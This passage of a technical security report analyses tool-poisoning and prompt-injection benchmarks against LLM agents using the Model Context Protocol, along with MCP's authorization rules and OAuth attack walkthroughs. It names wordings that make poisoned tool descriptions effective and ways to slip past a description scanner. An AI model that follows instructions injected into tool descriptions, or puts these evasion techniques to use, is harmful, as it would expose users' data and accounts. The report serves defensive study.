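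The 72.8% is for one model, OpenAI's o1-mini, the most vulnerable of 20 model settings. The average over all 20 was 36.5%. Comparing 72.8% with the later study's 22.9% therefore compares a maximum with an average. Shaikh and Montaruli themselves suggest comparing 72.8% with Nova Pro's 49.7% instead, but even those two figures measure different things.

Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the model wrote a call to a legitimate tool that would carry out the malicious action, and did not check what happened next. They counted a call to the poisoned tool as a failure, reasoning that such a call is not stealthy. In the 2026 study, 1,067 of the 2,113 vulnerable cells are based on calls to the malicious server's own tools. Many of these would be failed attacks under Wang and colleagues' rules. Many of the failures they recorded would also have been successes if judged by the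 2026 study's rules.

Shaikh and Montaruli are right that MCPTox measured only whether a model produced a matching call, but they say this of all previous MCP benchmarks, and two others checked the effects. Zhang and colleagues ran real tools and then inspected the agent's workspace, for example to see whether sensitive data had changed. In *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran 32 cases in a sandbox, each five times on each of eight models, and looked for files or log entries that only a successful attack would leave behind.

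| Study | What counts as success | Average rate | Highest rate for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The model writes a call to a legitimate tool that serves the attack | 36.5% | 72.8% (o1-mini) |
| Zhang and colleagues | The workspace shows that the attacker reached the goal | 40.4% | 60.9% (DeepSeek-V3.1) |
| Liu and colleagues | The expected side effect appears in the sandbox | 88.2% | 99.7% (GPT-4o) |
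| Shaikh and Montaruli | The agent makes a suspicious call, or a request reaches the receiving server | 22.9% | 49.7% (Nova Pro) |

Liu and colleagues used a stricter test of success, requiring physical traces, but still found the highest rates in the table. Their models were older than most in the 2026 study, but age can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek-R1 had rates of 70.9% in MCPTox, 90.0% in the sandbox tests of Liu and colleagues, and 3.6% in the tests of July 2026, so the rate clearly depends on more than the model.

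The wording of the attack accounts for some of the variation. Wang and colleagues found that an effective poisoned description states when to act, what to do and why it is necessary. When they copied attacks from a benchmark for hostile tool results into tool descriptions, almost none worked, and they attribute this to the attacks not stating when to act. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, fits this pattern. It followed 61.8% of the MCPTox attacks, but only 2.6% of the attacks in which Zhang and colleagues appended a bare command to a tool description.

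In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, malicious instructions in tool descriptions succeeded in 20% of cases on average, while instructions in a tool result that were written as if they came from the user succeeded in 46%. Invariant suggested that models may give tool descriptions more authority than tool results, but the location of the text seems to matter less than whether its wording suits that location.

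The earlier benchmarks showed that more capable models are often easier to poison because they follow instructions more carefully. Wang and colleagues found that larger Qwen3 models, and those with reasoning switched on, were more vulnerable. They also found that no model refused more than 3% of the attacks. The 2026 results cast doubt on this link between capability and vulnerability as a general rule. The newest Claude models were among the most capable tested but had the lowest rates, and Claude Opus 4.8 refused often. Among Mistral's three models, however, the largest still had the highest rate.

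### What the frameworks contributed

Nine of the twelve frameworks, counting direct use of OpenAI's interface as one, had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. If all nine had the same underlying rate, differences at least this large would occur by chance about 91% of the time (chi-squared test, χ² = 3.30, 8 degrees of freedom, *p* = 0.91).

The test assumes that the cells are independent, but they aren't, because every framework ran the same scenarios on the same models. Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge this and offer the statistic only as a description. Pooling the models also hides some variation between frameworks. For a typical model, the rates under the nine frameworks spanned about 10 percentage points, but for Llama 4 Maverick they spanned 36.5. A framework can evidently change how a particular model responds, though these changes largely cancel out in the average.

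The frameworks outside the cluster differ for mechanical reasons, none of them intended as a defence against poisoning:

- **Pydantic AI, 16.6%.** This framework refuses to register two tools with the same name. In 14 scenarios the malicious server copied the name of a legitimate tool, so the run stopped before the model saw anything. These 250 cells count as resistant. Without them, the attack succeeded in 123 of 492 cells, or 25.0%, much like elsewhere.
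- **AG2, 4.6%.** Its executor, the part that carries out the model's calls, rarely completed the outgoing request. No request reached the receiving server in any AG2 cell. The models still wrote the malicious calls, and a developer who connected the tools differently could let them through.
- **smolagents, 34.4%.** Here the model writes Python code, and it sees tools as Python objects with documentation attached. The researchers think that safety training on the usual structured tool definitions carries over poorly to this format, but they did not test that explanation.

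The treatment of duplicate names also affects some frameworks inside the cluster. For LangChain, Google ADK, DSPy, LlamaIndex and smolagents, the researchers' own connecting code merged the two servers' tool lists and kept the malicious definition whenever two names collided, because these frameworks' adapters would otherwise fail or drop one of the definitions. A failure would have protected the user much as it did under Pydantic AI. The frameworks' reported similarity therefore comes partly from a decision in the test code, at least for the 14 scenarios with copied names.

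The stronger evidence that frameworks lack a defence comes from their source code. For each of the eleven, the researchers located the point where the tool description enters the model's context, and found that the code did not check the content there. None looked for embedded commands, web addresses or encoded text, limited a description's length, or compared a new description with the previous one. Some had features that resemble a defence. Agno can ask the user to confirm a call, but does not show the user which description prompted it. The smolagents sandbox limits what the agent's code can do, but not what the model reads.

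Applications built on these frameworks can add their own prompts, permissions and approval dialogs. In November 2025, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, tried four poisoning attacks on seven finished applications. Of the 28 combinations of attack and application, the attack was blocked in 16, limited in 7 and fully successful in 5, 4 of them in Cursor. One of the four attacks was nearly the same as Invariant's addition tool, and Cursor still followed its instructions seven months after the disclosure.

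Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model, the opposite of what the 2026 framework study found. Their evidence is thin, because they did not use the same model in every application and they attribute several of the successful defences to refusals by the model. Cursor ran with its default selection, and some other applications with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Still, applications can differ in ways that libraries do not. Two text-only applications were immune to the attack that relied on a disguised link because they could not display one.

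### A scanner for tool descriptions

Shaikh and Montaruli also built a simple version of the missing check. Their scanner examines each description when a server registers its tools. It flags descriptions longer than 500 characters, text in common encodings, and phrases that look like instructions, such as a command followed by a tool's name or a web address.

The scanner rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios. To measure false alarms, the researchers ran it on 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers, and it flagged 9 of them (7.2%). Six of the nine sensibly referred the model to another tool on the same server, which many attacks also do.

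The instruction rule caught every attack that the scanner detected. The encoding rule caught nothing because the encoded attacks used a simple letter-substitution cipher that it did not cover, and the length rule caught no additional attacks. Of the 25 scenarios that the scanner missed, some delivered their instructions in tool results or other places that it does not read. Others phrased the instruction as a company policy, wrote it in another language or used invisible characters.

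The scanner's result of 20 out of 45 is probably optimistic for real use. The researchers chose the rules with these kinds of attack in mind, and an attacker who can read the rules can rephrase a description until it passes. The scanner would stop careless attackers with almost no delay, since it runs once when a session starts and needs no language model. Shaikh and Montaruli therefore call it a partial control, to use along with checks for changed descriptions and checks on the content of tool results.

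### Five rejected security reports

Before publication the researchers sent five reports to four organisations, and all five were rejected.

| Recipient | Problem reported | Reason for the rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers of the MCP software development kit | Rug pulls | The host should review tool calls. A change notification is no protection, because the attacker controls it |
| LangChain | Data from MCP servers reaches the model without validation | The library should pass the data on exactly as it arrives, and is the wrong place to validate it |
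| LangChain | A function skips the check of tool arguments against their schema | The function works as intended |
| Microsoft, for its framework AutoGen | A server can alter a tool's schema | The attacker must already control the server, and AutoGen's documentation describes MCP servers as trusted |
| deepset, for its framework Haystack | Tool poisoning | Users decide which servers to trust, and should vet them like any other outside service |

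(AutoGen is a separate project from AG2, so the report to Microsoft does not concern the framework in the tests.)

Shaikh and Montaruli describe the result as an accountability vacuum in which the maintainers of each layer hold another layer responsible. This slightly overstates the problem, because most respondents name someone who should act. The MCP maintainers name the host, and Microsoft and deepset in effect name whoever chooses the server. There is also a good engineering reason for a general-purpose library to pass data on unchanged, since its maintainers can't know which instructions are legitimate in a particular application.

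But the people named often can't do what the replies expect of them. Reviewing tool calls works only if the host shows them in full, which Cursor's dialogs did not. Vetting a server beforehand does not stop a rug pull, and none of the tested frameworks would report the changed description. Microsoft's reply also treats trust as all or nothing. A company may trust an outside server to check bank details without wanting it to influence what the agent does with unpaid invoices, as in Microsoft's own account of a rug pull.

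deepset agreed to explain the risk more clearly in Haystack's documentation. For now, developers who use these frameworks as they come depend mainly on the model, and no provider guarantees by contract that its model will resist injected instructions. Eight of the 18 model names in the study carry no date, so a provider can replace the model behind the name, and a developer who chose it for its low attack success rate would have to repeat the tests to find out whether the rate had changed.

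## How MCP's authorization rules changed from 2024 to 2026

MCP's authorization rules cover who may call a server and with what credential. They do not cover the server's text, which the agent frameworks pass to the model unchecked. The maintainers have changed the rules in every revision since the first, mostly to close gaps that appeared once servers moved off the user's machine.

### Five revisions

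The first revision of MCP, dated November 2024, had no authentication. Its designers mainly had local servers in mind, but Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) shows that it also had an HTTP transport. Developers could therefore put a server on a network without a standard way to tell its callers apart.

The revision of 26 March 2025 added a login based on OAuth 2.1, a draft that combines the older OAuth standards and builds PKCE into the authorization-code flow. Clients still registered with the MCP server itself, according to WorkOS, which sells login software. So a team that only wanted to offer a search tool also had to handle client registration.

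In the revision of 18 June 2025, the maintainers separated the roles of MCP server and authorization server. An MCP server now publishes Protected Resource Metadata, a short document that names the authorization server responsible for its logins. To keep tokens from working at more servers than the user intended, the same revision also required clients to name the server for which they want a token, as WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026) explains.

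Client registration remained awkward. WorkOS reports that most corporate identity providers switch off Dynamic Client Registration (DCR) by default, because it lets anyone create client records and an attacker could flood the system with them. Registering each client by hand avoids this, but operators can't do it for clients they don't know about. On 25 November 2025, MCP therefore added Client ID Metadata Documents (CIMD) as a recommended method. The underlying proposal made CIMD a SHOULD, meaning a recommendation that developers may depart from for good reason, and DCR a MAY, meaning it is optional.

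The revision of 28 July 2026 deals with clients that use many authorization servers at once. A client must now check which authorization server answered a login, and must not reuse its own credentials at a different one. The revision also deprecated DCR, but DCR will keep working until a later revision removes it. Under Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), a client that supports every method should try pre-registered details first, then CIMD, then DCR, and finally ask the user to type the details in. DCR will therefore stay in use wherever an authorization server has not adopted CIMD.

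Older revisions also stay in use. *MCP Specification Compliance*, from the database company pgEdge, describes the company's MCP server, which supports all five revisions at once and handles each request according to the revision it follows. A new rule protects a connection only if the program responsible for the check has adopted the rule.

### A login to a remote file store

Suppose Mira, the account manager with three connections, adds a remote file store at `files.example`. Its authorization server is at `login.example`. She asks her assistant to open a contract. Under the July 2026 rules of Model Context Protocol, the programs exchange and check the following values:

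1. The client calls the file store without a token. The store refuses with status 401 and returns the address of its resource metadata and the scope it needs, `files:read`.
2. The client fetches the resource metadata, which names `login.example`. It then fetches that server's own metadata, which lists its addresses and features. If the metadata does not list PKCE support, the client must stop.
3. The client records the authorization server's issuer, the address that identifies it, together with the PKCE verifier for this login.
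4. The client opens Mira's browser at `login.example`. The request contains the client's ID, a return address, the scope, the PKCE challenge and a `resource` parameter with the address of the file store.
5. The client's ID is itself a web address. The authorization server fetches the document at that address and checks that it contains the same ID and lists the return address.
6. The authorization server shows Mira the client's name and the host name of the return address, and she approves.
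7. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with an authorization code and its own issuer in a field called `iss`. The client compares `iss` with the issuer it recorded in step 3.
8. The client sends the code, the PKCE verifier and the `resource` parameter to `login.example`, which returns an access token.
9. The client sends a `tools/call` request to the file store with the token in a header. The store checks that the token is valid, that the store is its audience and that its scope includes reading. It then returns the contract.

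If Mira later asks the assistant to save a change, the client also needs `files:write`. It should request the old and new scopes together to keep the old one. After a few such requests, the token may permit much more than the current task requires, so the scope check does less to limit a poisoned tool.

In step 5, CIMD replaces registration. The client's developer publishes one document, which an authorization server with no prior record of the client can read on demand. The server's operator can accept clients from any domain or only from domains it trusts. This partly addresses South's complaint about anonymous DCR records, because whoever controls the domain is responsible for the document. However, the document identifies only the software, not which copy of it is running or which agent is using it.

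CIMD is weakest for desktop applications, which usually receive the authorization code at `localhost`, an address on the user's own machine. A malicious program on that machine can present the assistant's public ID and wait for the code at a `localhost` address. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* states that CIMD can't prevent this by itself. The authorization server must show the return address's host name and should add a warning when a client lists only `localhost` addresses, but Mira would see "localhost" for the legitimate program too.

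Step 5 also exposes the authorization server to attack, because the server fetches an address that a stranger supplied. An attacker could point it at a machine inside the operator's own network, a technique called server-side request forgery.

### A token issued for another server

Suppose Mira's assistant also uses a note-taking server that relies on the same authorization server, `login.example`. The note-taking server's operator is dishonest, keeps the token that arrives with her calls, and sends it to the file store.

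The audience check in step 9 stops the attack, even though the token is genuine and current, identifies Mira, and may have the scope label the file store expects. When Mira logged in to the note-taking server, her client named that server in the `resource` parameter, and the authorization server made that server the token's audience. The file store must reject a token issued for any other server, so it answers with status 401.

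According to Model Context Protocol, this works only if the authorization server can bind tokens to an audience. If `login.example` ignored the parameter and issued tokens without a specific audience, the file store would have to reject them unless it could verify in another way that they were meant for it. If it rejected them, Mira could not log in. A developer would then have a reason to remove the check, but doing so would let the note-taking server's operator in.

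Audience binding does not help if someone steals a token issued for the file store, since the store accepts it from anyone who presents it. Authorization servers should therefore issue access tokens that expire quickly. Clients often hold a refresh token too, which they use to get new access tokens without another login. For clients that can't keep a secret, such as most desktop programs, the authorization server must replace the refresh token regularly.

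### Why a server must not forward the token it receives

The file store's MCP server might fetch files from a separate storage service instead of keeping them itself. Its developer could have the server forward Mira's token to that service, but MCP forbids this practice, which is called token passthrough.

Besides damaging the logs, passthrough undoes the audience check. Mira's token names the MCP server as its audience. A storage service that checks the audience would reject the token, so passthrough works only if the service accepts tokens issued for others. The dishonest note-taking operator could then skip the file store and send Mira's other token directly to the storage service. This would also bypass any limit that the MCP server enforces, such as hiding certain folders.

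The MCP server must instead use a separate token, which it gets from the storage service's own authorization server by acting as an OAuth client. Each token then works in only one place, so a thief who steals it from one connection can't use it on the other.

The ban on token passthrough does not specify whom the second token must represent, so a server that uses one credential for all its users, like Mira's customer-database server, also complies.

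### A mix-up between two authorization servers

Suppose Mira next connects a translation tool, whose operator also runs its authorization server, `attacker.example`. In a mix-up attack, the operator tricks her client into handing over an authorization code that an honest authorization server issued:

1. Mira starts a login to the translation tool. Her client records `attacker.example` as the issuer and opens her browser there.
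2. The attacker's server redirects the browser to `login.example`. It copies the client's ID and PKCE challenge into the new request, but changes `resource` to the file store.
3. Mira sees a genuine login page that names her own assistant, and approves.
4. `login.example` sends the authorization code to her client's return address.
5. The client assumes it is completing the login to the translation tool, so it sends the code and the PKCE verifier to `attacker.example`.
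6. The attacker redeems both at `login.example` and obtains a token for Mira's files.

PKCE does not prevent this, because the client gives the attacker the verifier. The file store's audience check does not prevent it either, because the token is for the file store. This form of the attack assumes that the client has no key to authenticate itself with. CIMD removes one small obstacle for the attacker, since the ID that the client sends to `attacker.example` is also valid at `login.example`.

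The issuer check in step 7 of the login stops the attack. The response from `login.example` contains that server's address in `iss`, but the client recorded `attacker.example`, so it must discard the response before sending the code anywhere. The client must compare the two values exactly as written, so even an extra slash at the end counts as a difference. The maintainers consider this check a low-effort defence against an attack that is more common in MCP, where one client deals with many servers (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

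The client must validate `iss` when it is there, but the authorization server only SHOULD send it. What the client does about a missing value depends on whether the authorization server's metadata declares support for the field:

| Metadata declares support | `iss` in the response | What the client does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Present | Compares it with the recorded issuer |
| Yes | Absent | Rejects the response |
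| No | Present | Compares it with the recorded issuer |
| No | Absent | Continues with the login |

The last row still allows a mix-up attack. The client checks the metadata of the authorization server it believes it is using, which here belongs to the attacker, who can declare no support for `iss`. If the honest server, `login.example`, also omits `iss`, the client continues and the attack succeeds. Whatever her client does, Mira's protection therefore depends on the honest server sending `iss`, which the specification recommends but does not require.

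The rule is lenient because a client that rejected every response without `iss` wouldn't work with authorization servers that don't send it yet. According to the Model Context Protocol specification, a future revision is expected to require authorization servers to send `iss`.

A related rule protects the client's own credentials. An MCP server can change which authorization server its metadata names. A client that received a secret from the old authorization server might then send it to the new one. If an attacker had altered the metadata to name their own server, they would collect the secret. The client must store these credentials separately for each issuer and register again when the issuer changes. If the client was pre-registered, the application should show an error instead of trying the old credentials. Clients that use CIMD don't have to register again, because their ID is a public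 URL that any authorization server can look up.

### Whether OAuth is now mandatory

SiliconANGLE described the July 2026 revision as bringing "a move to mandatory OAuth 2.1". Its article draws on *The New MCP Specification*, a post from the network-security company Akamai. In it, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri claimed that the update forces developers to adopt strict OAuth 2.1 requirements.

The press claim is wrong if taken literally. Model Context Protocol states that authorization is optional for MCP implementations, as do the March 2025 and June 2025 texts. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, which lists the differences from the November 2025 revision, includes no change to this clause. The rules for the HTTP transport only recommend that servers authenticate their connections. The June 2025 text also allowed clients and servers to agree on a method of their own (Model Context Protocol,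 2025).

The claim holds in a narrower sense, because if an HTTP server follows MCP's authorization rules, its authorization server must implement OAuth 2.1. That excludes two older methods, in which the application collects the user's password or the token passes through the browser's address bar. But MCP has used OAuth 2.1 since March 2025, so this was not new in July 2026. SecurityWeek's phrase, "stronger authentication standards", is more accurate.

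| Rule in the July 2026 revision | Strength |
|---|---|
| A server requires authorization | Optional |
| An HTTP implementation that supports authorization follows MCP's rules for it | SHOULD |
| The client names the intended server in `resource` | MUST |
| The MCP server checks that it is the token's audience | MUST |
| The client uses PKCE and stops if the authorization server does not list support | MUST |
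| The authorization server sends `iss` | SHOULD |
| The client checks `iss` when the response contains it | MUST |
| Clients and authorization servers support CIMD | SHOULD |
| The client uses stored credentials only with their issuer | MUST |
| The authorization server issues short-lived access tokens | SHOULD |

The requirements below the first row matter only to developers who have chosen to use authorization.

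### Requests without sessions

The July 2026 revision also changed how a server keeps track of its clients. Previously, a client began with a handshake, and the server could give it a session ID to send with each later request. Model Context Protocol explains that this tied the client to one of the operator's machines unless the machines shared a store of sessions. The new protocol is stateless. Each request contains everything the server needs, so any machine can answer it.

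The revision removes the session ID, which an attacker could steal and use to impersonate its owner. Zavodchik and colleagues say this ends the hijacking of protocol sessions. They also welcome a new rule that servers can ask the user for input only while handling a request from the client. They worry most that developers must now build protections that the protocol used to provide. They wrote before the final release, and Akamai sells products that protect such servers, but most of their concerns are specific enough to compare with the rules.

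The client now sends its protocol version, capabilities and usually its name with every request, in the `_meta` field. An attacker could add entries to this field claiming to be an authenticated administrator, and a server that doesn't verify them might accept them. MCP forbids servers to infer a client's identity from earlier requests, but the name in each request is still only the client's own claim. Zuplo's glossary, which is based on the specification, advises developers not to base security decisions on the name. The access token also comes with every request, so a server can take the caller's identity and role from the token and ignore such claims in `_meta`.

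The same field can make split identities easier to trace. The maintainers have standardised the names of the entries that hold a trace identifier, so a call can carry the same identifier from the host to the MCP server and on to the services behind it. An investigator could then connect Mira's request to a specific database query without having to match them by time. This works only if every organisation records the identifier and shares its logs. The identifier is also not proof of who made the call, because the client supplies it.

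#### State that passes through the client

Some tools need an answer from the user partway through a call. Suppose Mira asks the assistant to delete three files and the file store's server requires her confirmation. The server returns a question and a text field called `requestState`, which holds the information needed to continue. The client collects her answer and repeats the original call with the answer and the unchanged field, so the server doesn't have to store the request's state between the two calls.

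An attacker with an account at the file store could exploit this. The server checks that the attacker owns the three files, writes their names into `requestState` and asks for confirmation. The attacker's client replaces the names with those of Mira's files. If the server relies on its earlier check, it deletes them. Zavodchik and colleagues warn of this kind of tampering, and an example in the maintainers' May 2026 announcement shows how easily it could happen. In that example, the server asks for permission to delete three files, and the `requestState` is unsigned Base64 text that anyone can decode into a step number and three file names.

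Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* requires servers to treat the state field that clients return as input from an attacker. If the field affects authorization, access to data or the server's business logic, the server must protect it against changes. One way is to use a keyed hash. The server computes *t* = HMAC(*k*, *s*), where *s* is the state and *k* is a key that only the server's machines hold, and sends both *s* and *t*. When they come back, it computes the hash again and rejects the request if the result differs from *t*. An attacker who edits *s* can't produce the matching *t* without *k*.

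A valid hash shows that the server created the state, but not that the right person returned it. An attacker might get a copy of Mira's state and send it with a different login. To prevent this, the server should include the user's identity, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the original request in *s*, and check all three. These are SHOULD rules, but a server that omits the user's identity may be exposed to the hijacking that Akamai describes. Even with these checks, the same user can submit the state twice before it expires, so a server that handles one-time actions, such as redeeming a voucher, must keep its own record of what it has accepted.

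Zavodchik and colleagues object that the specification leaves the implementation to each developer. This is partly true. The specification suggests suitable methods, and the official development kits include code for them, but the kits differ. According to Model Context Protocol's beta documentation, the TypeScript kit applies no protection unless the developer turns on a helper. The Python kit has a component that seals every outgoing value and verifies every returned one, as described in Model Context Protocol's *request_state*, so a developer who doesn't know the rule is safer with that component in place.

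Servers can also keep state by giving the model a handle, such as a shopping-basket number, to use in later calls. A handle is an ordinary tool argument, so the rules for `requestState` do not apply to it. If handles are easy to guess, an attacker can try other people's. A handle is also in the model's context, so a poisoned description from another server could include an instruction to copy it elsewhere. The server can prevent both attacks by checking that the user named in the token owns the handle.

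#### Routing headers

Each HTTP request now repeats the method and the tool's name in its headers, `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name`. A gateway, a program that stands between clients and servers, can read these without opening the message body. Zavodchik and colleagues point out that an attacker could send headers that don't match the body. If the gateway allows `read_file` and blocks `delete_file`, the attacker can put `read_file` in the header and `delete_file` in the body. The gateway lets the request through, and the server deletes the file.

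Under the specification, a server that reads the body must compare it with the headers and reject any mismatch with status 400 and error code -32020. An older server would not make this comparison, so the specification recommends that a gateway enforcing policy on these headers reject requests that declare an older protocol version or none. This matters as long as servers like pgEdge's support both old and new revisions.

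The Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced the headers forbids gateways and servers from trusting header values in security-sensitive decisions, although the project's release announcement presents the headers as something gateways can use to authorize calls directly. For example, if a header names a customer account, the server must still check that the user has access to it. Gateways can safely use the headers to refuse calls early, provided the server makes its own decision about the remaining calls.

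A server can also ask clients to copy chosen tool arguments into headers. Akamai's researchers warn that a developer might choose a password or a customer's personal data, which every proxy and logging system on the route could then record. The maintainers advise against choosing such arguments, but their advice is a SHOULD NOT, which permits exceptions, and clients cannot reliably recognise sensitive arguments.

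Two of Akamai's concerns involve optional extensions. MCP Apps lets a server display interactive panels in the host, and an attacker who has stored malicious content on the server could use a panel to ask for a password. Hosts run the panels in a sandbox and send any action through the normal consent process. This protects the host, but a user can still type a password into a convincing form. The Tasks extension lets a call continue in the background, so an attacker could start expensive work and disconnect. The operator has to set limits on this work, and can do so because the server decides which calls become tasks.

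### What the rules leave open

The authorization rules do not apply to local stdio servers, such as the one that connects Mira to the code host. Her personal access token has no MCP audience and no issuer check, and the code host alone determines what it permits and when it expires. To get the protections of the OAuth login, she needs a remote server for the same service.

A remote server can also avoid the authorization rules by not requiring a token. If it answers the first request without one, the client has no authorization server to contact and nothing to check.

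The rules do not cover tool descriptions either. Authorization determines whether a client may request the tool list, not what the list may contain. Since July 2026, servers have had to tell clients how long they may reuse a list before fetching it again. This limit is for efficiency and does not prevent the next list from containing an altered description.

The November 2025 revision states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and recommends that developers build consent and access controls into their own applications (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

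## Login flaws found in remote MCP servers

In May 2026 a team led by researchers at Fudan University published a study of how remote MCP servers handle logins. They counted how many servers ask callers for credentials, then tested the OAuth logins of 119 servers and found at least one flaw in each.

### A census of 7,973 servers

The researchers took 28,715 candidate endpoints from FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. They contacted the candidates and kept the 7,973 that were live MCP servers. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools without authentication, 30.45% used OAuth, and the remaining 29.00% used static tokens or keys, which stay the same until someone replaces them.

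One of the open servers exposed a customer database. But the researchers say that most of the open servers they sampled looked like tests or demonstrations, and a server that only searches public documents doesn't need a login. The 40.55% figure is therefore a poor measure of how much private data outsiders can reach.

The census leaves out servers that the two search engines don't index, such as those behind firewalls or on private networks. The total is uncertain even for public servers. Censys runs a third search engine, and its *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports 12,520 MCP services at 8,758 internet addresses on 28 April 2026.

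### From 2,428 OAuth servers to 119 tests

In the census, 2,428 servers (30.45%) used OAuth, and 1,118 of those offered Dynamic Client Registration (DCR). The researchers could test 119 of the 1,118, and all 119 had a flaw. This finding therefore covers 4.9% of the OAuth servers and 1.5% of the census.

The 119 servers are not a random sample either. All of them offered DCR, and the most common flaw concerns DCR, so its frequency can't be applied to the 1,310 OAuth servers that don't offer DCR. The testers also logged in with their own accounts, which probably favoured services open to anyone over servers that companies run for their own staff. Administrators may have set up stricter logins on those staff servers.

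Of the 2,428 servers, 1,118 (46%) support DCR. The researchers conclude that developers often choose DCR for convenience, partly because all 1,118 advertise a registration address. That share is 100% by definition, since these are the servers with DCR, so 46% is the better figure.

Flawed logins are also common outside MCP. The researchers cite a 2022 test of 100 ordinary OAuth providers with a tool called OAuch, in which 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed. Finding flaws in all 119 MCP servers tested is therefore less surprising than it sounds, and the kinds of flaw matter more than the number of flawed servers.

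### How the researchers tested a login

The researchers used GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code as the MCP client and sent its traffic through Burp Suite, a program for recording and altering web requests. Their own plug-in for Burp Suite worked in four stages:

1. It picked out the OAuth messages and sorted them by return address, the place where the browser delivers the authorization code. An address on the user's computer indicates a login between the client and the MCP server. An MCP server's address indicates a login between that server and the service behind it.
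2. It joined the messages of each login. A value called `state`, which the client sends with its request and expects to get back, links the request to the reply. The authorization code links the reply to the token exchange.
3. It ran passive checks on the recorded traffic, for example to see whether both logins used PKCE and whether `state` was hard to guess.
4. It ran active probes, which sent altered requests. It tried, for instance, to register a client with an attacker's return address, to log in with an invented client ID, and to redeem a code twice.

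The researchers manually inspected the consent pages in a browser because the plug-in couldn't assess what a user would see. They also checked all 379 of the plug-in's alerts by hand and confirmed 325. Most of the false alarms arose because the plug-in followed at most five redirects and missed checks that came later. The researchers found one flaw that the plug-in had missed, and from this they calculate that it detected 99.69% of the flaws. That figure doesn't account for flaws that both the plug-in and the researchers missed.

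When a complete attack would have required another person's account, the researchers stopped after confirming the vulnerable condition and tried the remaining steps only in a controlled environment. The 325 confirmed flaws are therefore missing or weak checks, and some may not let an attacker take over an account.

### Nine flaws in four categories

| Category and servers affected | Flaw | Missing check | Servers |
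|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic client registration, 115 | Malicious registration | The authorization server restricts the return addresses that strangers may register | 114 |
| | Blind trust in clients | The authorization server confirms that a client ID exists | 12 |
| Delegated authorization, 18 | Inconsistent PKCE | The MCP server also uses PKCE with the service behind it | 12 |
| | Altered routing data | The MCP server verifies the return address stored inside `state` | 7 |
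| Open client environment, 102 | PKCE downgrade | The authorization server insists on a hashed challenge | 81 |
| | Consent page bypass | The authorization server shows the user where the code will go | 72 |
| Common OAuth mistakes, 34 | Open redirect | The authorization server compares the return address with the registered one | 28 |
| | Weak `state` | The value is present and unpredictable | 3 |
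| | Code replay | The authorization server cancels a code after its first use | 6 |

The nine counts add up to 335, ten more than the reported total of 325, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The difference is too small to change the overall findings.

The delegated-authorization flaws look rare partly because many servers could not have them. Of the 119 servers, 81 had a second login to a service behind them, and 40 of those kept routing data inside `state`. Seven of the 40 (17.5%) failed to verify it.

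Malicious registration was found on 114 of the 119 servers, but it doesn't always put users in danger. Many honest clients that rely on open DCR have return addresses that the operator has never seen. A server that accepts any address lacks a useful restriction, but the user still has to approve the login. The danger therefore depends largely on whether the consent page shows where the code will go, and on 72 servers it did not. Since only five servers were free of malicious registration, at least 67 of those 72 had both flaws. That number is a better guide to the danger to users than the finding that all 119 servers had some flaw.

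### Taking over an account through registration

One of the tested servers gives coding assistants access to the errors that a company's applications have reported. An attacker could have taken over an account there as follows:

1. The attacker reads the authorization server's public metadata and finds the registration address.
2. The attacker registers a client whose return address is on the attacker's own website. The authorization server issues it a valid client ID.
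3. The attacker builds a login link with this ID and return address, and persuades a user of the service to open it.
4. The user sees the service's real login page, logs in and approves.
5. The authorization server sends the authorization code to the attacker's website.
6. The attacker exchanges the code for an access token and calls the server's tools as that user.

Most of the protections in the OAuth login don't stop this attack. The return address matches the registered one because the attacker registered it. PKCE doesn't help because the attacker started the login and can choose the verifier. The token also has the right audience, since the attacker wants to use it at the server it was issued for.

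The missing check is a restriction on return addresses at registration. *When MCP Meets OAuth*, by Obsidian Security, which sells security software for cloud services, reports that some servers accept only addresses on the user's own computer, links that open an installed application such as Cursor, and approved domains. This blocks the attacker's website, but it also blocks every new web-based client until the operator approves its domain, which removes part of the reason for offering DCR.

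The same flaw still appears in new software. OSV's *CVE-2026-79786* (2026) describes it in the monitoring program Coroot, whose registration endpoint accepted any correctly formed return address from anyone. An attacker could send a login link to a signed-in user and capture the authorization code.

Open registration can also have milder effects. Corgea's *n8n has Open Redirect in MCP OAuth Consent Flow* describes a flaw in the automation program n8n, which sent users who clicked "Deny" to an attacker's website because it didn't check the redirect address. The redirect carried no authorization code, so the attacker had no access to the account but could show the user a fake login page.

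OAuth specialists knew of this risk before MCP existed. In *MCP DCR redirect urls as open redirectors*, a December 2025 email discussion in the working group that maintains OAuth, Aaron Parecki pointed to the group's existing security guidance. That guidance describes how an attacker can register a client and then send a deliberately faulty login request to make the authorization server forward the user to a phishing site. Another participant asked whether changing the specification could keep MCP developers from repeating the mistake, since telling them about it might not be enough.

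### Changing the return address between two logins

An MCP server that connects to another service handles two logins at once. While the user logs in to the service, the MCP server must keep track of which of its own clients is waiting and where to send that client's authorization code. Some servers store this information in the `state` value of the service login, which passes through the user's browser and comes back with the service's reply.

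The researchers found such a server among tools for managing databases. The attack on it ran as follows:

1. The attacker starts a login at the MCP server and receives the link to the login page of the service behind it.
2. The attacker decodes `state`, replaces the return address inside it with one on the attacker's website, and encodes it again.
3. The attacker sends the altered link to a user, who opens it and approves the login at the service.
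4. The service sends a valid authorization code to the MCP server, together with the altered `state`.
5. The MCP server reads the return address from `state` and redirects the browser there with the user's authorization credentials.
6. The attacker uses them to take over the account.

The service behind the MCP server correctly sent its reply to the MCP server's registered address. The MCP server then wrongly trusted `state`, which had passed through a browser. It should have verified that `state` was unchanged and that the address inside it belonged to the waiting client. The researchers recommend a simpler design, in which the server stores the address and puts only a random reference to it in `state`.

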